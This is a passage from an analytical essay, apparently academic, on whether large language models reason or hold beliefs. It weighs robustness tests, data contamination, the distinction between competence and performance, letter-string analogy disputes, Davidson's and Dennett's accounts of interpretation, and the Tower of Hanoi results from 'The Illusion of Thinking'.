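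Accuracy fell further in a second test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a reasoning trace, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

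The extra length of the problems does not explain o1-preview's drop, since the model scored 94% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added two relevant clauses. Some models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs do not reason formally and instead imitate steps from their training data.

The results of the first test, which used new names and numbers, have replicated poorly. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed the effect in four of those eight.

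The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. They argue that mistakes in arithmetic are not mistakes in reasoning, which is another way of denying the second premise.

In reply to an earlier statistical criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a "true reasoner" who solves a problem should also solve every version that changes only the names. They admit that people sometimes slip, but expect this to be extremely rare on such easy problems. They are therefore taking "robustly" to mean almost without exception. That standard may describe an ideal reasoner well, but the likelihood ratio depends on how often a competent but fallible reasoner would fail, and small drops in accuracy provide little evidence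 about that.

The failures caused by irrelevant clauses are harder to explain away. Długosz and colleagues did not retest them, and GPT-4o's drop of more than 30 points is too large to attribute to chance or bigger numbers. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt this test because Apple had not released it. They traced the failures of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to the stage at which it selects which operations to perform. A single adjustment to the parts of the network involved in that stage corrected about half of the failures. This suggests that the model had an orderly procedure for word problems and that the extra clause disrupted one step.

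Training models to write reasoning traces has helped in some tests but not in others. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting statements to mathematics problems in Bangla. One small model without reasoning training fell from 53.7% to 13%, while small reasoning models did better overall but still lost between 14 and 20 points. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) gave models irrelevant or misleading information while they used software tools. In most settings, the models that reasoned at length were somewhat less robust than the others, partly because they invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible.

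In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that unhumanlike failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". Her main example is the kiwi problem, but the models that failed it date from 2024, so it can't by itself show that such failures have persisted. The two studies from 2026 support the claim better, though one used small models and the other a rather different kind of task. The closest thing to a robustness test for the strongest models of late 2026 is the DeepMind test, which uses families of question variants. Most of the errors on it came from misread pictures, however, so they reveal little about reasoning.

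### Contamination and novelty

Altered problems are useful partly because a model's training data may contain the original test items or close variants, a problem known as data contamination. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. In the Apple study, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on most sets of new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included older theory-of-mind tests. Kosinski later wrote forty false-belief tasks of his own.

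Direct proof of contamination is rare because companies seldom disclose their training data. Researchers usually respond by testing models on new items, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how new the items must be. Changing the names in a false-belief story hardly makes it new to a model trained on hundreds of such stories. A story with a different situation and several conflicting beliefs is newer, but it still has something in common with the old ones. Grzankowski and colleagues call the question of how much novelty is enough "murky" and think a deflationist who relies on robustness should have an answer.

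The likelihood ratio suggests a partial answer. An item is new enough if the explanation one wants to rule out predicts failure on it. New names are enough to test whether a model has memorised the exact wording of a problem, and new numbers are enough to test whether it has memorised the answer. The kiwi problem tests more generally whether the model applies a familiar type of solution to any problem that looks suited to it. On this view, how new an item must be depends on the kind of memorisation being tested.

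Ullman worries that a model might be trained on so many variations that it covers all the likely examples without learning to reason about minds. This hypothesis predicts success on nearly any item a tester would think of, so more items of the same sort cannot refute it.

Inflationists reply that familiarity and wording also affect how people do on tests. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Millière and Buckner note that people find this easier when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. A standard that required performance not to depend on familiarity would therefore disqualify people too. This is a good objection to that standard, but it doesn't excuse every kind of dependence. People find abstract rules hard, but few would say that Sam expects chocolate in a bag she filled with popcorn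 herself.

### When later models pass

Ullman thought it likely that later models would pass the altered tests, and they now pass most of them. This does not show that the argument was wrong about GPT-3.5. The argument is about one model at a time, and GPT-5's answers are no evidence that an older network with different training had the same abilities. The pattern of GPT-3.5's errors still makes it unlikely that the model was keeping track of what Sam and John knew.

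The argument goes wrong when people extend it from the models tested to LLMs in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this when they suggested that more training data would not improve the reasoning of language models. Their evidence was narrow. Training a small model, Phi-3.5, on problems with one additional clause did not help it with problems that had two. Models have since gone from school arithmetic to research mathematics, though developers changed the kind of training as well as the amount.

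A later pass by the same model can show that a failure understated its ability. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, answering without a reasoning trace, said Jake believed the box held shoes. When they asked "Why?", it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had written the label. Judged on its first answer alone, Claude would have seemed less able to follow such stories than it was. The follow-up question may have given it a hint, but it did not give the solution.

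Researchers disagree more about how much passing a test should raise the probability that a model has the capacity being tested. Kosinski argued that if LLMs pass the standard tests, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or give up the tests. Ullman rejects this choice, arguing that we can trust a test for children and doubt it for machines because we also know something about what led each to pass. Mitchell gives a good reason to treat them differently, which is that tests designed for people rely on the test-taker not having memorised a large part of the internet.

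These are reasons to give a machine's pass less weight than a child's, but Rushing's objection still applies to anyone who gives it no weight. A deflationist can reasonably answer each pass with a harder alteration, as long as they let the evidence from the passes accumulate. But harder alterations tend to require other capacities besides the one they are meant to test, which makes the second premise more difficult to establish. The story of the flower on the suitcase may already have this problem.

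## Telling a failed performance from a missing competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' competence, their knowledge of their language's grammar, from their performance, the use they make of that knowledge. Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and many get lost in a clause like "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) attributes such failures to limits on memory and attention. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

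Psychologists use the distinction to study minds that can't explain themselves. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies a puppet show, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they already knew about falling. Chimpanzees, similarly, might fail to learn English only because their throats can't produce the sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which suggests that he lacked the underlying competence.

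Firestone wanted the same care taken with machines, but defined competence as a system's underlying knowledge, and a deflationist could object that this assumes LLMs know things. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this objection by defining competence simply as the capacity to meet a standard of success. They complain that AI researchers readily suspect that a model has passed a test without the competence, but seldom that it has failed a test despite having it.

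Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more hesitant about how well the distinction between performance and competence carries over to models. Human failures often have temporary causes, such as distraction, which experimenters can control. An unfair test of a model is not quite the same kind of cause. Millière finds a closer parallel to human performance failures in models whose internal mechanisms compete with each other.

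### Three auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in LLMs: task demands, limits on computation at answer time, and interference between mechanisms.

A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar by showing models pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asking which sentence was more grammatically correct, 1 or 2. To answer, a model needs to be sensitive to grammar, but it also has to interpret the question and express its verdict as a number. So they also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking the question.

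They tested 13 models, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. Comparing probabilities generally gave better scores than asking outright, and two families of models did little better than chance when asked. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller for larger models, which fits the idea that larger models handle the extra demands better. Millière and Rathkopf classify answering the question as an auxiliary demand. They call it a demand because it lowers performance, and auxiliary because making explicit judgements about sentences is a different ability from tracking grammar.

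But removing a demand can also make a test easier to pass without the competence. Hu and Frank gave the models trick problems. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. When they compared only the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers, small models slightly favoured the correct ones. But these models much more strongly preferred strange answers that were neither, so passing the easier test is weak evidence that they could solve the problems.

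The people and the models in one experiment can also face different demands. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, LLMs did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something, just as the training may have taught the people.

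A limit on computation can hide a competence, just as a ban on pen and paper can. Theorists have shown that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers. Writing a reasoning trace gives it more passes, but a cap on the trace's length limits how many, which matters for puzzles with long solutions.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, an experimental model they built to do more computation without writing more text. It can run one block of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few repetitions, Huginn gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks". After more repetitions,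 it gave "glow sticks" the higher probability. Only the amount of computation had changed, so Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model had a latent competence.

A single choice between two words is weak evidence, but Geiping and colleagues also found that extra repetitions improved Huginn's results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically. It is less clear what the repetitions do. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internal states during arithmetic and found little evidence of structured hidden steps, though it could not rule them out. Huginn also did significantly better on school mathematics when it wrote out its steps. So a model that fails after a little computation may succeed with more, but that success doesn't show that the extra computation was reasoning.

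The evidence for interference comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Millière reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) found three phases in the training of one such network. The network first memorised the answers to its training examples, then formed a circuit (a group of connected parts) that carried out a general algorithm for any sum, and finally lost the memorised answers. Once the circuit had formed, the network had a general method, but the memorised answers still interfered on new sums until they were gone.

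Networks like this can suddenly start to get new sums right long after they have mastered their training examples, which researchers call "grokking". Anyone judging by the score alone would date the competence too late. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several algorithms for the same task, so a cruder one could in principle interfere with a better one. Millière considers these cases the closest to the human distinction. They are also the hardest to establish for a commercial LLM, because researchers found them by analyzing the internal workings of a very small network.

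### How a failure loses its force

For a long time, LLMs were notoriously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought, because the model receives text as tokens instead of individual letters.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a wrong answer counts against the model's ability to count. Suppose a model that can count would still get the question wrong with probability 0.9, because it can't see the letters, and a model that can't count would get it wrong with probability 0.95. The ratio is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. After a wrong answer, someone who gave the model a 0.5 probability of being able to count should lower it only to 0.486. A correct answer would be better evidence, because it is twice as likely from a model that can count, and it should raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.67.

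Tokenization excuses a failure to count letters only when the tokens hide the letters. If someone types the word with a space between the letters, the model will usually receive each letter as a separate token. Suppose a model that can count would fail this version with probability 0.1, and one that can't would fail with probability 0.8. A failure would then lower the probability that the model can count from 0.5 to 0.11. So anyone who gives the original failure almost no weight because of the tokens should treat a failure on the spaced-out word as strong evidence that the model can't count.

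### The dispute over letter strings

The longest-running argument about an auxiliary factor concerns puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

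Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting training data. They shuffled the alphabet and also used steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They moved two to twenty letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in each prompt. With b and u swapped, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e.

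On the simplest puzzles, across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On more complex puzzles the difference was smaller, since people did badly too. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that LLMs make errors on shuffled-alphabet puzzles because they are bad at counting, which they need to do to work out each letter's position in the list. When given a tool for writing and running code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. That was about as well as people did, and significantly better than GPT-4 did without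 the tool. With the tool, it did equally well on a second, newly created shuffled alphabet.

The details mostly support Webb and colleagues. On puzzles that involved extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong, and it used code to find the size of the step only on the one it got right. Nearly half of its errors also followed a rule that fitted the example. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule may be to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Webb and colleagues state that GPT-4 used code only to find letters' positions. But in their worked example the code also produced the final string, though GPT-4 had already described the rule in words and wrote the program itself.

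The comparison is flawed because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without the tool to give only its answer, but let GPT-4 with the tool write out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the counting. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked the models which letter came just before or after another in the new alphabets. The models were mostly right when that was the whole question, but finding neighbours several times while also looking for a rule may still have been too hard for them.

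Counting doesn't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found, either. They also had people and GPT-4 fill in a blank in a grid of digits. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, people did about as well (72% before, 77% after), but GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%. When they asked GPT-4 where the blank was, it answered correctly for all nine positions. They had prompted it to answer as briefly as possible, so the drop might be due to a lack of room to compute, but they did not test this.

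In the newest study (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*), Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five recent models 1,200 puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, apparently without a code tool.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
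| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on steps of two, and four of the five models, all except GLM-5.3, did better. When Long and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to low reasoning effort, it scored 89.3% on steps of one, about ten points less than at high effort. Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, from a set of puzzles that was already public, so some of the models may have trained on it. Even so, it is now hard to maintain that LLMs as a class can't handle an unfamiliar alphabet. Results from newer models don't settle whether GPT-4 could reason by analogy but failed because it miscounted.

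### When an excuse is legitimate

A deflationist may find all this too convenient. Every test of an LLM requires something besides the capacity in question, so an inflationist who wants to keep ascribing that capacity will always find something else to blame for a failure. Suppose someone claims to speak Mandarin but never understands any, and blames one speaker's accent, the next speaker's speed and then the handwriting in a letter. Any of these excuses could be true, but if the person always has another one ready, no test could refute the claim.

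This is a fair complaint about excuses that nobody checks. But an excuse is a claim about what caused a failure, and experimenters can test it like any other causal claim. A good one should meet four conditions:

1. Its defenders name the factor in advance and say which items it should affect.
2. Someone removes the factor without doing the reasoning for the model.
3. Performance then recovers.
4. The factor lies outside the process that produces the model's successes.

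An excuse that has to meet these conditions can fail, as the one about Nim's throat did. Firestone describes a similar case in machine vision. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered whether blurry vision, a restricted choice of answers or pictures unsuited to machines could explain the failure, and found that none could. That made it safer to conclude that these networks, which were an older type than LLMs, lacked the competence.

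The counting excuse holds up fairly well. Webb and colleagues proposed it after the failures, but they used it to make a new prediction, that a code tool would help, and with the tool performance recovered to about the human level. The excuse is weaker on the second condition, because the tool came with permission to write a trace. A cleaner experiment would print each letter's position next to it and still ask for only the answer.

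It is harder to say whether counting meets the fourth condition. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the cause of the failure is among the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. GPT-4 doesn't need to count with the ordinary alphabet, since it has seen m follow l many times. If it solves those puzzles by finding the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" and then recalling what comes next, counting is not part of its reasoning. If it merely continues familiar strings, it has no ability to reason by analogy that bad counting could have hidden. The rules that GPT-4 stated when it had the tool favour the first explanation, though evidence from inside the model would be stronger.

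The fourth condition also means that the same factor can excuse a failure on one test and not on another. For example, being bad at counting may excuse a wrong answer to a letter-string puzzle, but it can't excuse a wrong answer about the number of r's in "strawberry" if the question was whether the model can count.

### Failures that tools and longer traces repair

When a tool repairs a failure, whether the model had the competence depends partly on what the tool did. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a capacity missing from a model on its own may be present in the system made up of the model and its software. They compare this to the view of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. On this view, GPT-4 and its code tool could together solve the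 letter puzzles, even if GPT-4 alone lacked the competence.

Deflationism is usually a claim about the model, however, so it still matters which work the model did and which the tool did. GPT-4 found the rules and wrote the programs itself, so it is reasonable to say that the tool fixed its counting and not its reasoning. If it had passed each puzzle to an analogy-solving program built by someone else, its success would show only that it could describe the puzzle.

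A longer trace is less of a problem, because the model writes every step itself. But "a failure of reasoning" can mean that someone couldn't reason or that they didn't on that occasion. A person who blurts out that the coat costs $3, then works it out with a pencil and gets $1.50, was able to reason but didn't the first time. The same can be true of a model that gets a problem wrong when it has to answer at once and right when it can write a trace. The second answer is good evidence that the model has the competence, but it doesn't make the first answer a reasoned one. That matters to anyone who plans to run the model without a trace to save time.

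There also has to be some limit on the help. A program that tried every string of letters would eventually hit on the right answer, but that wouldn't show that it could reason by analogy all along and only needed more time. Models also don't always fail for lack of time. In the tests by Long and colleagues, GLM-5.3 took an average of 64 seconds on puzzles with one-letter steps, while GPT-5.4 at high effort took 11. Elapsed time is a poor measure of computation, since it also depends on the company's servers, but nothing in those results suggests that GLM-5.3 failed for lack of time.

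## Catastrophic error and the limits of interpretation

Both sides of the dispute accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count strongly against an ascription. The reason is not obvious, since a system would seem to need beliefs before any of them could be false. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich describes a case that suggests a reason. Mrs T., an elderly woman who was losing her memory, could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. It seems wrong to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, even though her answer was correct.

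### Belief as part of a pattern

Donald Davidson's account of interpretation explains why. Suppose a traveller hears the speaker of an unknown language say "grun" whenever it rains. The obvious guess is that "grun" means "it's raining", but this assumes the speaker has noticed the rain. If the speaker could be wrong about the weather every time, "grun" might mean anything. The traveller can observe only what the speaker says and when, and has to work out meanings and beliefs together. Davidson concludes that the traveller must assume the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

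In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson argues that we identify a belief by its place among other beliefs. He asks whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they had no idea that it is a large, cool, solid body circling a hot star. We can easily understand one mistake about the earth in someone whose other beliefs about it are mostly true. As the mistakes accumulate, we have less reason to say that they are about the earth, or about anything in particular.

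We often predict what people will do by working out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and what it would then be rational for them to do. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that a system has beliefs if the stance predicts its behaviour well. In one of his examples, a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. If the boy believes that 25 minus 12 is 11, he should also be willing to say that 11 plus 12 is 25, but perhaps he isn't. Dennett thinks there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes. This hardly matters for one mistake, because the boy plainly knows that he is selling lemonade. If he made mistakes like this about everything, we would have no basis for predicting what he would do.

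Davidson and Dennett think that having beliefs consists, roughly, in being open to interpretation as having them, so they can hold that an interpreter's failure to find any beliefs shows that there are none. Grzankowski and colleagues mention both views as ways to get from the appearance of a mind to the claim that there is one. On Fodor's account, by contrast, a belief is an internal state with the right causal role, so disordered behaviour is only evidence that a system lacks beliefs. It would still be good evidence, since states with that role would normally produce more orderly behaviour.

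Interpretation can also support inflationism. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Cappelen and Dever that starts from the everyday observation that LLMs answer questions. Answering makes sense only together with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a model answers, we are also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. But this connection can also count against inflationism, because if no set of beliefs and intentions fits a model's replies on some subject, we have a reason to doubt that it was answering, as we do with Mrs T.

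### How much incoherence a thinker can survive

If thinkers had to be perfectly coherent, there would be no thinkers. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considers using a truth table to check 138 independent beliefs for consistency. The table would have $2^{138}$ lines, and a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe to finish.

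Cherniak therefore asks for much less. A thinker must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would be useful given its beliefs and desires, and must sometimes remove an inconsistency in its beliefs. "Some" is vague, but people who are bad at probability can clearly meet the standard. The standard also explains the verdict on Mrs T., who could infer nothing from McKinley's assassination.

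When psychologists found systematic errors in human reasoning, philosophers argued about whether people could turn out to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen argued that they could not. He held that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular inferences. A theory of people's reasoning competence has to fit the same intuitions, so that competence cannot fall short of the standards. Cohen therefore attributed the errors to lapses in performance, ignorance, or experimenters applying the wrong standard. Stich and Richard Nisbett had already objected to this kind of view that some people would probably endorse the gambler's fallacy, that a run of losses makes a win more likely, even on reflection, and that their endorsement would not make it good reasoning.

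Cohen's argument wouldn't protect LLMs in any case. If the standards come from human intuitions, nothing guarantees that a model's competence will match them.

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Stich grants that we could not ascribe beliefs to someone whose thoughts had no coherence at all, but he denies that the errors psychologists have found come anywhere near that limit. He also thinks we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves, so we cannot interpret those who are too unlike us. On this view, a system could be using a good general method even if its errors left us unable to say what it believed. That would help an inflationist about reasoning, but not one who relies on our ordinary habit of saying what LLMs believe.

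### Wrong answers that follow a rule

The error rate alone does not show whether a profile is catastrophic. Suppose a pupil answers 26 for 52 − 38, 35 for 71 − 46 and 145 for 253 − 118. All three answers are wrong, but in every column the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, whichever was on top. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the programmers' word "bug" for errors like this. They reproduced pupils' wrong answers by changing small parts of a correct procedure. A pupil with a different bug turns a 0 into a 9 when borrowing but forgets to borrow from the next column, and gets 158 for 103 − 45.

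The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would get every answer wrong on a test where all the problems required borrowing, and every answer right on a test where none did. Someone guessing at random would do badly on both. Because of the errors, we can't credit the pupil with knowing how to subtract. But the errors also support the claim that the pupil follows a procedure, since we can say what the procedure is and use it to predict their next answer exactly.

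### Marks of a catastrophic profile

Four signs suggest that an ascription no longer explains even a system's successes: results no better than chance, errors with no pattern, failure on core cases, and no recovery after correction. Any one of these signs can be misleading on its own.

The score expected from guessing depends on the test. On a long series of true-or-false questions, a score of zero is strong evidence that someone knows the answers and is reversing them. When the answer could be any number, guessing also gives a score near zero, so the score alone does not show whether a pupil is guessing or consistently following a faulty procedure.

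To test whether errors are regular, one has to predict them on new problems, since anyone can invent a rule that fits a list of old answers. Regular errors can rule out a disordered profile, but the orderly process that produces them may still be shallow pattern matching. GPT-3.5's wrong answers about the popcorn and the cat were very regular, because they always matched the original stories, and that counted against its having theory of mind.

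Core cases are the simplest ones that involve the capacity and little else. For subtraction, 3 − 1 is a core case and 4003 − 1997 is not. Mrs T. failed on a core case when she couldn't say whether an assassinated man was dead. People will disagree about which cases are core for richer capacities, as they do about how finely to define the capacity.

A correction is a fair test of recovery if it addresses the fault and doesn't reveal the answer. The improvement should also carry over to new problems, since a model may just be agreeing with whoever corrects it. Explaining how to borrow in subtraction might help the pupil with the bug, but a tired accountant already knows how to add, so explaining addition wouldn't help.

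### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use the connection between thought and rationality to argue for a broad deflationism:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, since if ChatGPT did think, it would have to be both rational and not rational. Premise 1 is about evidence rather than wrong answers. As Millière and Buckner explain, the idea is that a model's evidence consists only of statistical facts about language, such as the probability of the word "bananas", and that those facts don't support conclusions about the fruit. This objection would still apply if everything ChatGPT wrote about bananas were true, so a better error profile could not answer it.

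Millière and Buckner reply that LLMs may have internal states that represent things outside language. Posttraining, for example, might favour such states because they help the model give accurate answers. If some of a model's states represent bananas, its premises need not be only about words. They also point out that the argument leaves open whether LLMs think about words.

Premise 2 depends on how rational a thinker has to be. If thinkers must respond correctly to all their evidence, no person is a thinker. If they need only meet Cherniak's minimum, a few bad inferences would not make premise 1 true. Stoljar and Zhang need a standard that people meet and ChatGPT doesn't. They may have one, because they think all of ChatGPT's conclusions about the world would lack support. But this depends on ChatGPT's only evidence being facts about words, which Millière and Buckner dispute.

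In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) contend that the argument fails and leaves open the possibility that LLMs think only by association. Such thinking would be arational, meaning that it doesn't involve responding to reasons, well or badly. When rain reminds someone of a song, the thought of the song isn't a mistake about the evidence. If LLMs think this way, inflationists are right that they think, and deflationists are right that they don't reason.

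### Answers that change with the prompt

Millière and Buckner summarise a narrower worry from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who think there is strong evidence that LLMs have internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the prompt. A belief is supposed to explain what someone does in many situations. If a model calls a bridge safe when asked one way and unsafe when asked another, saying that it believes the bridge is safe explains only one of its answers.

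Some changes in a model's answers are harmless. A model asked to play a flat-earther is not contradicting itself any more than an actor would be, and new information in a prompt should change the answer. Changes are troubling when they come from details irrelevant to the question, like the accidental double space in Ullman's prompt. How much these changes matter depends on how common they are. A model that gives the same answer to 95 of 100 rewordings has something very like a stable belief, while one that answers yes half the time and no the other half does not. For the cases in between, Millière and Buckner mention David Chalmers's proposal to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would share some but not all features of human beliefs.

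Unstable beliefs are less of a problem for reasoning. A model could waver about whether the bridge is safe and still draw the right conclusion each time from the view it had just stated.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that reasoning models fail catastrophically comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

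- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space have to change sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
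- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write reasoning traces, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude's first error came as early as the fourth move.

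Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter traces although they had room for longer ones. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities that hold up beyond a certain complexity.

One illegal move spoiled a whole solution, so a success rate of zero does not mean that the models were guessing. With ten disks, Claude's first error typically came after about 100 moves. There are six possible moves from one peg to another, and at most three are ever legal. Someone choosing at random would therefore make 100 legal moves in a row less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

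Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that wrote that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, several models were highly accurate, though over only a few trials.

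The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a later version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The point about length does not explain the collapse at eight disks, since Lawsen calculates that 64,000 tokens, the limit for most of the models, would be enough for 12 or 13. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before they had to. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move with eight disks usually came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and abbreviating an answer would not explain an illegal move. The programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because standard solutions probably appear in the training data.

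Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue had trouble from four disks onwards, and often made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

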